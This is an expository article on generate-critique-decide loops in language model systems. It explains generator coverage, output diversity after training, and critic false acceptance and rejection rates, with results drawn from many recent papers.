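# Generate-critique-decide loops in language model systems

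## The loop, its three roles and the case for it

A generate-critique-decide loop is a way to get better answers from a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more) by checking drafts before the user receives one. The generator writes a candidate answer, and the critic examines it for faults. The decision module then accepts the candidate, asks for a revision, starts again, requests another check, or stops without an answer. The loop runs while the system is in use, and most designs do not change the underlying model.

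Programmers use such loops to write and repair code, and mathematicians now use them on research problems. *Turing Agent* (2026), a paper on formal proof checking, describes repeated generation, critique and revision as an increasingly common way to organize mathematical agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. In one such system, Rethlas, a generator writes complete proofs and a verifier checks them. Rethlas accepts a proof only when the verifier lists no critical errors or gaps. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Liu, who helped develop Rethlas, reports that the system, running on GPT-5.5, settled an open question about algebraic groups in 44 minutes. GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, gave a wrong proof for the same question. The proof that Rethlas accepted still had a flaw, because it cited a theorem from a survey article that, as stated there,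 does not include the claim the proof needed.

### What each role receives and sends

The generator receives the task and, from the second round on, an earlier candidate with the critic's report on it. It produces a candidate, which may be complete, such as a whole program, or partial, such as the opening steps of a proof.

The critic receives the task and the candidate and sends a report, which can be a bare verdict, a score, or a list of faults with their locations and suggested remedies. Papers also call the critic a verifier, evaluator, validator or referee. The decision module receives the report, along with a record of earlier rounds and of the calls, time or money left, and sends an instruction. A round is one pass of messages through all three components.

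What a component does not receive also matters. In Rethlas, the generator keeps a record of dead ends by working in one continuous context, the text a model has available when it writes. Each finished proof goes to a fresh verifier that has only the proof and its references. Liu explains that this keeps the reasoning behind the proof from distracting the verifier.

Rounds make up longer phases of work. An expansion phase adds new candidates or variants of existing ones, and a verification phase checks existing candidates and removes or repairs the faulty ones. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models both phases. In verification, each of many agents selects some of its candidates, tests them, receives test results from its neighbors and discards the candidates that the evidence rules out. In expansion, each surviving candidate branches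 into several new ones.

### Two rounds on a small function

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, or `None` if the list is empty. The median is the middle value in order of size. With an even number of values, it is the average of the middle two. The decision rule is to accept when the critic reports no fault and to give up after five rounds. In the first round the generator sends this candidate:

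```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The critic is a model that can run code. It tries the function on the list 3, 1, 2 and gets 2, which is right. On the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it gets 3. Its report reads: "Fault in the last line. For 1, 2, 3, 4 the function returns 3, but the median is 2.5. When the count is even, average the two middle values." The decision module registers one fault and four remaining rounds. It sends the generator the instruction "revise", with the old code and the report attached, and the generator answers with a new candidate:

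```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    mid = len(xs) // 2
    if len(xs) % 2 == 1:
        return xs[mid]
    return (xs[mid - 1] + xs[mid]) / 2
```

The critic runs the same two lists, gets 2 and 2.5, and reports "No fault found." The decision module sends "accept", and the user receives the revised function.

The code the user receives also has a bug. The task asked for `None` on an empty list, but both versions crash on one. The critic never tried that case, so it passed a faulty candidate, which is a false acceptance. In the opposite error, a false rejection, the critic reports a fault in a correct candidate. A sound verifier is a checker, usually a program, that never passes a candidate that breaks the stated specification. Testing two lists doesn't make the critic a sound verifier, because the specification covers every list.

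Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, ran into the same problem on 15 programming tasks. Their checker ran one visible test per task, and a model's first answers passed all 15. One of those answers then failed the hidden tests. The loop had no chance to fix that answer because the checker had found no fault in it.

False acceptances do more damage when a system builds on accepted results. In *Bolzano* (2026), a system for open mathematical problems, several provers work in parallel and a single verifier updates their shared notes. If the verifier accepts a wrong lemma, the notes can carry it into later rounds.

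### How researchers have filled the roles

One model can fill several of the roles. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used a single model with three prompts, one for the first draft, one for feedback and one for revision. The feedback prompt asked for specific faults and concrete remedies, and the model could see earlier drafts when revising. The loop ran for at most four iterations and returned the last draft, so the decision module did little more than determine when to stop. Across seven tasks, from dialogue to code, the loop scored on average about 20 percentage points higher than one call to the same model. On several of those tasks, the score was based on which answer human or GPT-4 judges preferred.

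Other groups moved parts of the work out of the single model. *REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023) trained a separate critic. Its training data came from corrupting correct solutions, for instance by changing an operator in an equation, and pairing each corrupted version with a message that named the type of error and often its position. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) kept one model but gave it a search engine and a code interpreter to check its answers. Without these tools, the gain was smaller or absent in most tests.

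*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among an Actor that attempts the task, an Evaluator that scores each attempt, and a Self-Reflection model that turns a poor score into written advice. The advice goes into a memory that usually holds one to three entries. The Actor then starts the task again, rather than revising its previous attempt as in Self-Refine.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that the language models of the time could neither plan reliably nor check plans. In their LLM-Modulo design, outside critics check the plans. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether a travel plan stays within budget. Soft critics, which may be language models, judge style. A controller combines the critics' reports and writes the next prompt. The loop outputs a plan only when every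 hard critic has passed it, so if those critics are sound verifiers, every plan it outputs follows the rules they check.

In *Cognitive Modeling with Scaffolded LLMs*, Tsvilodub, Franke and Carcassi (2024) studied how to describe a scene so that a listener can tell it from similar ones. They offered a more general vocabulary, sorting the modules of scaffolded LLM systems into proposers, evaluators and selectors. Proposers act as the generator and supply alternatives, while evaluators act as the critic and assess those alternatives in context. Selectors are rules that combine the other modules' outputs. Unlike a selector, a decision module can also order a further check or end the work without an answer.

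This last role gets more attention in recent systems. In *LoopArena* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, a controller model reads a report on the work so far, without access to the code itself, and orders more work, a focused check or a stop. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) uses fixed rules, which do not assess the content of the agent's work, to choose whether to stop, reset or continue. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends naming every way a loop can end (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled, out of budget), so that no one mistakes an error for a success.

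Some designers also enforce the division of roles in software. In Ray and Goyal's VeriHarness, ordinary code decides whether to accept an answer and controls the budget, and a model's opinion of its own answer has no effect. In Danus, a multi-agent successor to Rethlas, workers can submit claims, but only the verifier can rule on them. According to Liu, the agent that leads the project cannot submit claims.

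### Neighboring methods

In single-pass generation, the system calls a model once and returns its output with no outside check or revision. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. It cannot delete an early mistake, though it can write a correction later in the text. Single-pass generation usually takes the least compute and is the natural baseline to compare a loop against.

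One call to a reasoning model is still single-pass generation. Developers train these models to write a long chain of thought before the answer, often hidden from the user, and that text may contain a draft, a check and a correction. But because this all happens within one call, no other component can repeat the check from a fresh context or replace it with a program, and no outside rule decides when to stop checking. A loop can use a reasoning model in any of its roles.

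Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates for the same task, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. It has a generator, a critic and a rule for choosing, but it never sends the critic's findings back to the generator. Tsvilodub and colleagues built such a system by removing the iteration from their own loop. This version, which they call "single-pass", samples ten descriptions and picks one. It did worse than one call to the same model, GPT-3.5. The full loop beat both when there were four or eight similar scenes to rule out.

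Majority voting, or self-consistency, needs no critic. The system samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer (Dong, Teleki and Caverlee, 2024, *A Survey on LLM Inference-Time Self-Improvement*). This works for questions with short answers but is much harder to apply to proofs or programs, where two correct candidates rarely look the same.

Tree search extends each partial candidate in several ways, scores the branches and develops the promising ones further. The scores guide the search, but they usually don't show the generator what to fix. The distinction between tree search and loops is not sharp, and Tsvilodub and colleagues describe their own loop as a partial search over a tree of descriptions. The tree search label is also disputed. Kambhampati and colleagues regard the tree in Tree of Thoughts, a well-known method of this family, as mainly a way to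 produce varied prompts.

In debate, two models argue for rival answers before a judge, who may be a person or another model. Unlike the debaters, the critic in a loop has no candidate of its own to defend, and "no fault found" is a valid result.

Preference alignment changes the model before anyone uses it. Developers collect judgments of which answers are better and train the model on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judgments first train a reward model to predict how well people would like an answer, and the language model is then trained to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Both methods use the judgments only during training, and neither checks the particular answer that a user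 later receives. Loops often run on models that already have this training. Gou and colleagues, for example, used a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

### The argument for the loop

The case for using a loop has five premises:

1. The candidates include a good one.
2. The critic tells good candidates from bad ones.
3. Criticism leads to real repair.
4. The decision rule keeps what is good and stops in time.
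5. The gain exceeds what the same resources would buy otherwise.

A loop can only return something its generator wrote, so its chance of returning a correct answer cannot exceed its coverage. Coverage is the probability that at least one of k candidates is correct, where k counts both first drafts and revisions. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a 2023 model that, with a sound plan checker in the loop, solved 82% of problems in Blocks World, a block-stacking puzzle, within 15 rounds. It solved only about 10% in a version that disguised the names of objects and actions. The checker worked as well as before, but the model rarely proposed a plausible plan.

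High coverage helps little if the critic cannot pick out the good candidates. When one model both generates and critiques, the loop's success depends largely on the generation-verification gap, which is how much better the model judges answers than it produces them on a given task. This gap can be small. Self-Refine, for example, gained almost nothing on math word problems, where the feedback mostly missed the errors. Using a program as the critic makes the model's own judgment less important.

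Repair can fail even when the critic is right. In one experiment by Ray and Goyal, a program checked a model's moves in 50 text-based games. The model won 14 games when the program returned only its raw error message, and 36 when the feedback also included the rejected command and the commands allowed at that point. If repair fails but the generator keeps producing varied drafts, the loop may still find a correct answer. It is then doing best-of-n sampling one draft at a time, and the effort of explaining faults is wasted.

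A poor decision rule can waste the work of the other components. For example, a loop that always returns its last draft will lose any better draft that came earlier. The engineer who ran a web-design loop at Anthropic regularly preferred a middle version to the final one. A rule that follows the critic's verdicts also depends on their accuracy, because it will discard a good candidate that the critic wrongly rejects. The critic doesn't depend on the rule in the same way, since it can judge drafts well even when the rule stops the loop too soon.

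Even if the first four premises hold, the loop may not be worth its cost, because the same money could pay for a larger model, a longer chain of thought, more samples or more training. On a game-building task, Anthropic's full system of planner, generator and evaluator cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, though its game worked and the single agent's did not. After a stronger model came out, the same engineer found that the evaluator was unnecessary on tasks the generator could now do reliably alone, but still helped on harder ones. A stronger model can therefore make the cost premise false for a given task even if the loop works as well as before.

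## How the generator produces enough different candidates

The first premise in the case for the loop is that at least one candidate is good. Whether this is true depends on how many candidates the generator produces and how much they differ.

### Coverage for independent attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so coverage, the probability that at least one attempt is correct, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.05 and k = 20, coverage is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, so a generator that is wrong 19 times in 20 can still give the critic at least one correct candidate on most problems.

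That figure assumes that all problems are equally hard. If p is instead 0.1 on half the problems and 0 on the other half, average accuracy is still 5%, but coverage is about 88% on the first half and zero on the second, or about 44% overall. More attempts can't raise overall coverage above 50%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that when problems differ in difficulty, putting the average p into the formula overstates the coverage of repeated attempts.

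Attempts at a single problem can also be too alike. If the last 19 attempts were copies of the first, coverage would stay at 5%. A second strategy helps if it works where the first fails. Suppose it has p = 0.1 on exactly the problems the first strategy cannot solve, and p = 0 on the rest. Ten attempts with each strategy give coverage of 1 − 0.9^10, about 65%, on every problem, compared with 44% for twenty attempts with either strategy alone.

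Researchers usually report coverage as pass@k, averaged over a set of test problems. They draw n samples per problem, count the correct ones, and compute the chance that k of them, picked at random from all n, include at least one correct sample. This works only up to k = n. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n samples per problem do not determine pass@k for larger k, however many problems the test contains. Any pass@k curve extended past n depends on an assumption about how many very hard problems there are.

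### Ways to expand

The simplest way to get more candidates is to call the model again with the same prompt. The model picks each token partly at random, so the answers vary. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked, makes them vary more. The samples are independent and can be generated in parallel, but many repeat each other. Bay and Yearick examined 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small older model, on 500 competition math problems. On the median problem, the answers were only as varied as a set of 13 equally common answers.

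Changing the prompt, the strategy or the model can produce solutions that the original set-up almost never would. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a benchmark in which models write formal specifications for 581 programming problems, three models all solved the same 214 problems. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved another 84 that the other two did not.

Recombining joins parts of earlier candidates. In the median example from the first section, one draft might handle lists of even length but crash on an empty list, while another handles the empty list but fails on even lengths. Joining the working parts of each can produce a correct function. Recombining helps only if the drafts have different faults.

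Splitting the problem lets the generator work on one part at a time. Suppose a proof has two halves and the generator gets each one right with probability 0.2, independently. A complete attempt then succeeds 4% of the time, and 20 complete attempts give coverage of about 56%. Twenty attempts at each half take roughly the same amount of writing but have about a 98% chance of producing at least one correct version of both halves. This helps only if the critic can recognize a correct half and the two halves fit together.

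The generator can also read its failed attempts before it tries again. In *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics in the proof language Lean, the solver repairs its proof over as many as 32 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 5.1% of the problems in one turn and 19.3% within 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6.0% and 18.4%. *CAM-Bench* reports these figures as pass@k, but each turn depends on the ones before it, so the formula for independent attempts does not apply.

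Old attempts can help the generator avoid repeating itself, but drafts in the context also tend to make similar drafts more likely. The nearest evidence comes from a task about choosing partners. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model delegated arithmetic questions to one of two partners, which were right 60% and 50% of the time. It made 50 choices and saw the record so far before each one. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a smaller model tended to settle on one partner within a few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs that was the worse partner. In further experiments, prompting models to balance exploration against exploitation often worked less well than choosing partners at random.

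A designer can make new attempts less like earlier drafts by starting some in an empty context, or by passing on a short lesson instead of the whole draft, as Reflexion does. However, a generator with no record of a failed approach may try it again.

### Repeated-sampling curves

The best-known early measurements come from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which tracked coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, as the number of samples grew 10,000-fold. Each tenfold increase in samples often added about the same amount of coverage. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one sample and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

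The curves are this slow because problems vary in difficulty. On a single problem, each further attempt cuts the chance that every attempt fails by the same factor. Across a benchmark, though, the easy problems are soon solved, and those that remain have a very small chance p of being solved on each attempt. Bay and Yearick show that if difficulty follows a Beta distribution, a common model, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), where a smaller α means more very hard problems. With α = 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many attempts.

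Some coverage curves flatten sooner. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported on 32 runs of GPT-5 on a hard mathematics benchmark. Coverage grew more slowly than the logarithm of the number of runs and seemed to level off below 50%. This limit applied to one model, and newer models have far exceeded it.

The simple formula can greatly overestimate coverage. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 100 research-level math questions. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 15% of its runs. If every question had been equally hard for it, it would have been expected to solve about 96 of them at least once, but it solved 44. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 20% of its runs but solved fewer questions, 40. Of the 44 questions Claude Opus 4.7 solved, it answered 19 correctly in three or fewer of the 20 attempts.

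The model that is most accurate on one try is therefore not always the best generator for a loop. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar, smaller reversal among newer models on engineering simulation code. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Gemini 4 Argon on one try (87.1% to 82.4%) but lower on three (93.5% to 95.9%).

A model with high coverage can also be very unreliable. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of business workflows, GPT-5.4 solved 91% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries but only 31% every time. A loop can improve results on the tasks the model solves only sometimes, but only if it can choose well among the candidates.

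### How training narrows the range of outputs

Preference alignment makes preferred answers more common and others rarer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues that when people disagree, RLHF gives the majority's choice far more than its share. If the original model writes two answers equally often and 60% of judges prefer the first, the ideal result of RLHF is a model that writes them in the ratio (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. With β = 0.1, a 60–40 preference becomes about 98 to 2. This sharpening hardly matters for a choice between synonyms, but it could nearly eliminate a proof approach that judges liked slightly less.

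Supervised fine-tuning can reduce diversity more than preference training does. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with a public checkpoint from every training stage. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning, where it learned to imitate solutions from two other models, and only another 4% in DPO, a form of preference training. The general assistant version lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and 23% in DPO. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% on average.

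Some of this lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which a loop does not need. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Even on HumanEval, the reasoning version scored higher than the assistant with one attempt (87.7% to 81.2%) but lower with 16 (95.7% to 98.2%). Fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's range. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models' outputs vary more than the texts they should resemble, and fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety.

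### Reinforcement learning at small and large k

The sharpest dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers during training and rewards the correct ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on math benchmarks. The trained models did better when given only a few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds.

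Later experiments with models of about 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern, though not in every case. The table gives results from *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Each figure is the percentage of problems the model solved at least once.

| Study and test | Base, k = 1 | Trained, k = 1 | Base, k = 256 | Trained, k = 256 |
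|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Omni-MATH | 10.2 | 25.1 | 69.1 | 68.3 |
| Zhou, MATH500 | 34.5 | 74.1 | 96.2 | 97.2 |
| Yuan and colleagues, MATH-500 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 96.2 | 93.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues, AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 53.3 | 46.7 |

Accuracy can rise while coverage falls. In a small example, strategy A solves 60% of the problems and strategy B solves the other 40%, each with probability 0.1 per attempt. A model that picks between them evenly has 5% accuracy and 64% coverage, meaning the expected share of problems solved at least once in 20 attempts. If training makes it pick A 90% of the time, accuracy rises to 5.8% and coverage drops to about 58%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) proves that in models like this one, where each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, every gain in accuracy makes some problem harder to solve. The result fails if one strategy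 is at least as good as the others on every problem.

Zhou traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. The training method draws eight attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of these groups contain no correct attempt, so the problem contributes almost nothing to training. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the model, and it can lose the rare solution before training ever rewards it. Zhou therefore trains normally only on problems that the base model solved at least once in eight tries, and keeps the model close to its original behavior on the rest. On Omni-MATH, the resulting model scored 29.0% with one attempt and 73.0% with 256, beating the base model in both cases. Any drawback of the kind Liu describes was either too small to show in these averages or appears only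 with more attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), a reply to the 2025 study, questions the value of the base model's successes after many tries. It reproduced the crossover but found that base models often reached the right final answer through flawed reasoning. When only answers with sound reasoning were counted, the trained model did better. The objection is strong for math tests with short numerical answers, which a model can hit by luck in hundreds of tries, but weaker for programs that pass thorough tests.

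Yuan and colleagues reply that a model can learn to solve new problems even while its total coverage falls. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems were no longer solved. Much of the loss in coverage came late in training. On two benchmarks, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass over the data raised average accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training mainly on problems with no success in eight tries kept pass@256 at or above the base model's level on all four benchmarks. The largest gain was ten points on AIME 2025, or three problems out of 30.

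The trained model is usually still the better generator for a loop that makes only a handful of attempts. In Zhou's experiment on Omni-MATH, it outperformed the base model even at 64 attempts. On MATH-500, however, Yuan and colleagues found the base model ahead by the eighth attempt.

### A crossover in self-training

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) tested whether a model can extend its own coverage by learning from its verified answers. Each task is to write a short program that transforms strings, such as one that turns "Zoe Lee" into "L". The generator, a version of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, sees two examples and proposes programs. An exact interpreter runs them on examples the generator has not seen. The system generates the tasks from known programs, so it needs no stronger model as a teacher.

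Strozzi began with a generator, v0, that had already had one round of fine-tuning on such tasks. In each round of self-training, the current generator attempted new tasks, and the programs that passed on the unseen examples became the training data for the next generator. After two rounds, the result was v2. The test had 200 easier and 200 harder tasks:

| Tasks | v0, k = 8 | v2, k = 8 | v0, k = 64 | v2, k = 64 |
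|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 46.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | 38.0% | 46.0% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

Going from 8 to 64 attempts on the easier tasks added 22 points for v0 but only 8.5 for v2. Strozzi repeated the training four times from different random seeds, and v0 was ahead at 64 attempts every time, on both sets of tasks. The trained model's coverage at 64 attempts fell below v0's even though the training data became more varied, with the number of different correct programs collected per solved task rising from 2.79 to 4.05.

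The experiment covers one small model, one artificial language and two rounds of training. Strozzi contrasts it with ProRL, a 2025 study in which much longer reinforcement learning on varied tasks raised coverage at every k and solved problems that the base model had never solved. Self-training of Strozzi's kind can reinforce only programs that the generator already finds. Within this experiment, a loop limited to eight attempts per task would do better with v2, and one allowed 64 would do better with v0.

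## Which errors a critic catches

A generator that solves a problem once in 64 attempts is useful only if the critic can pick out the correct one. The case for the loop depends on the critic being able to do this (premise 2). Two error rates measure how well a critic does it. The false acceptance rate is the share of faulty candidates that the critic passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct candidates in which it reports a fault.

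Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are correct, and the critic passes 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the faulty ones. It then passes 18 correct candidates and 16 faulty ones, so only 18 of the 34 accepted candidates, or 53%, are correct. In general, if a share p of the candidates is correct, the false acceptance rate is a and the false rejection rate is r, the share of accepted candidates that are correct is

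p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a).

This share is the critic's precision, and it falls quickly as correct candidates become rare. With one correct candidate in 64, the same critic has a precision of about 7%. Removing all its false rejections would barely raise that figure, but cutting its false acceptance rate from 20% to 1% would raise it to 59%. On hard problems, then, the reliability of an accepted answer depends mainly on the false acceptance rate. False rejections still matter because the critic may throw away the only correct candidate.

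*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures what a critic adds by subtracting the generator's accuracy from the critic's precision. This "verifier gain", which is 33 points in the first example, predicts the improvement from redrawing candidates until the critic accepts one. The critic's accuracy is a worse guide, because a critic that rejected all 100 candidates would be right 80 times and the loop would return nothing.

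### The generation-verification gap

The usual reason to expect judging answers to be easier than producing them is that a generator has to search a huge space of possible answers, while a critic examines one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes this argument using complexity theory. Anyone with a checker can build a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the two tasks differ by the work of searching. Whether an efficient method can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question. A hard Sudoku may take a long search to fill in, but checking a completed grid only requires reading its 27 rows, columns and boxes.

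Running tests on code has the same advantage. A program that took hours to write may run in a second, and the critic doesn't have to know how to write it. The advantage shrinks when checking requires the same knowledge as answering. A model that misremembers a birth year will probably also misjudge an answer that gives the wrong year. Across nine benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found larger verifier gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on factual and specialist knowledge. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no gap between answering and checking on factual questions for Qwen-2, and another in which models seemed better at answering than at checking.

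The argument is doubtful for research plans. A critic can notice a missing control group or an impossible budget, but it can only estimate whether the idea will work, because that depends on experiments nobody has run yet. *Rubric Curriculum RL* points out that choosing candidates by such an estimate raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any of them is correct.

Proofs written in ordinary language fall in between. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge each step of their own solutions to olympiad-level problems. Their verdicts matched those of human annotators more often than their steps were correct, but this is a low bar, because approving every step would match the annotators exactly as often as the steps were correct. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) cites a less encouraging case, in which Gemini Deep Think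 reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but graded olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy.

A more basic objection is that complexity theory compares the best algorithms for solving and checking, and a language model may use neither. If the model mostly retrieves patterns resembling its training data, an efficient way to check an answer does not help unless the model carries out the check. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) raised and tested this objection in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*.

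### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues chose tasks where a simple program can check any answer exactly. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. In graph coloring, it assigns colors to points so that no two connected points match. They also used two planning tasks, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, a version with disguised names. Each task had 100 problems.

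GPT-4 wrote an answer and was then prompted to check it. If the check found a fault, the generator received the criticism along with all earlier answers and criticisms, for up to 15 rounds. In later tests, a sound verifier replaced the GPT-4 critic and gave the generator a different amount of feedback in each variant. In the last variant it gave none, and GPT-4 received the original prompt again until the verifier passed an answer or the attempts ran out. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

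| Task | One call | GPT-4 as critic | Sound verifier, says only "wrong" | Sound verifier, names first error | Sound verifier, no feedback, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique made the results worse on three of the four tasks, most clearly on graph coloring. In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 passed only 6.5% of faulty colorings but rejected 113 of 118 correct ones. On Mystery Blocksworld it rejected 100 of 103 correct plans. The loop therefore discarded correct answers and went on to worse ones. GPT-4's accuracy as a critic on Mystery Blocksworld was still about 80%, because most of the plans it judged were faulty. Self-critique helped only on Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected just 15% of correct plans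 and passed 19% of faulty ones.

The written criticisms were often wrong too. On graph coloring, GPT-4 complained about connections that did not exist and often missed the real conflict.

With a sound verifier, accuracy rose on every task. On three of them, identifying the error helped hardly more than only marking the answer wrong. Removing the feedback also kept most of the gain, and 25 attempts without feedback beat every form of feedback on those three tasks. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the improvement came largely from making enough guesses and checking them exactly. Blocksworld fits this conclusion less well, since identifying the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, and 25 attempts without feedback reached only 72%.

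### Newer models on planning tasks

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a very different result with models from October 2024. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), self-critique with no outside checker raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3%. With a sound verifier in the same loop, accuracy reached 91.5%. On Mystery Blocksworld, self-critique raised accuracy from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as with the sound verifier.

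Their critic was instructed to go through the plan action by action, looking up the conditions each action requires, deciding whether they held, and writing out the resulting state. It also saw worked examples, and a vote across five separate critiques decided the verdict. On a harder Blocksworld set with up to seven blocks, a simpler version without examples or voting raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. When the researchers removed the definitions and step-by-step instructions and only asked the model to verify the plan by reasoning through it, accuracy reached just 57.5%. So the gain on this task depended on the model carrying out the checking procedure. The remaining errors were mostly false acceptances, whereas GPT-4's errors on graph coloring were mostly false rejections.

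By 2026 the original tests had become too easy to reveal much about critics. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, solved about 97% of problems on a planning benchmark that includes Mystery Blocksworld. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much larger problems, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, more than the best conventional planning program (234), and still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names. These results undercut the claim that language models cannot plan, but they measure how well the models generate plans, not how well they judge them. The 2026 evidence on judging comes from other tasks.

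### Four kinds of critic

The easiest critic to set up is the model that wrote the candidate, and the next option is a different model. Tanveer (2026) compared the two in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, using 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 52 correctly. Three critics reviewed all 100 solutions: Flash-Lite itself, gpt-oss-20b from another model family, and Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems.

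| Critic | Faulty answers passed | Correct answers rejected | Correct among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 7 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 34 of 41 (83%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 51 of 72 (71%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52 of 98 (53%) |

The choice between the first two critics depends on what the loop does after a rejection. A larger share of the answers the same-model critic accepts are correct, which suits a loop that discards rejected candidates and draws new ones. Tanveer's loop instead revised each rejected answer once, and final accuracy was 58% with the same-model critic and 64% with gpt-oss-20b. The test used 100 problems, too few to show whether that difference is real. The system also counted unreadable reviews as acceptances, and 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable, which partly explains its false acceptances. The weakest critic approved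 nearly everything and changed no final answer.

A model with tools can add evidence that the generator didn't have. It can run the code, search the web, or open a cited paper to check whether the theorem is there. It still has to decide what to test, as the median example showed. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking 19 models to write checking programs for 222 agent tasks, such as changing an online order or fixing a software bug. Each program was run on hidden solutions that included unusual but valid ones. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra, which did best overall, accepted 67% of valid solutions and rejected 95% of invalid ones.

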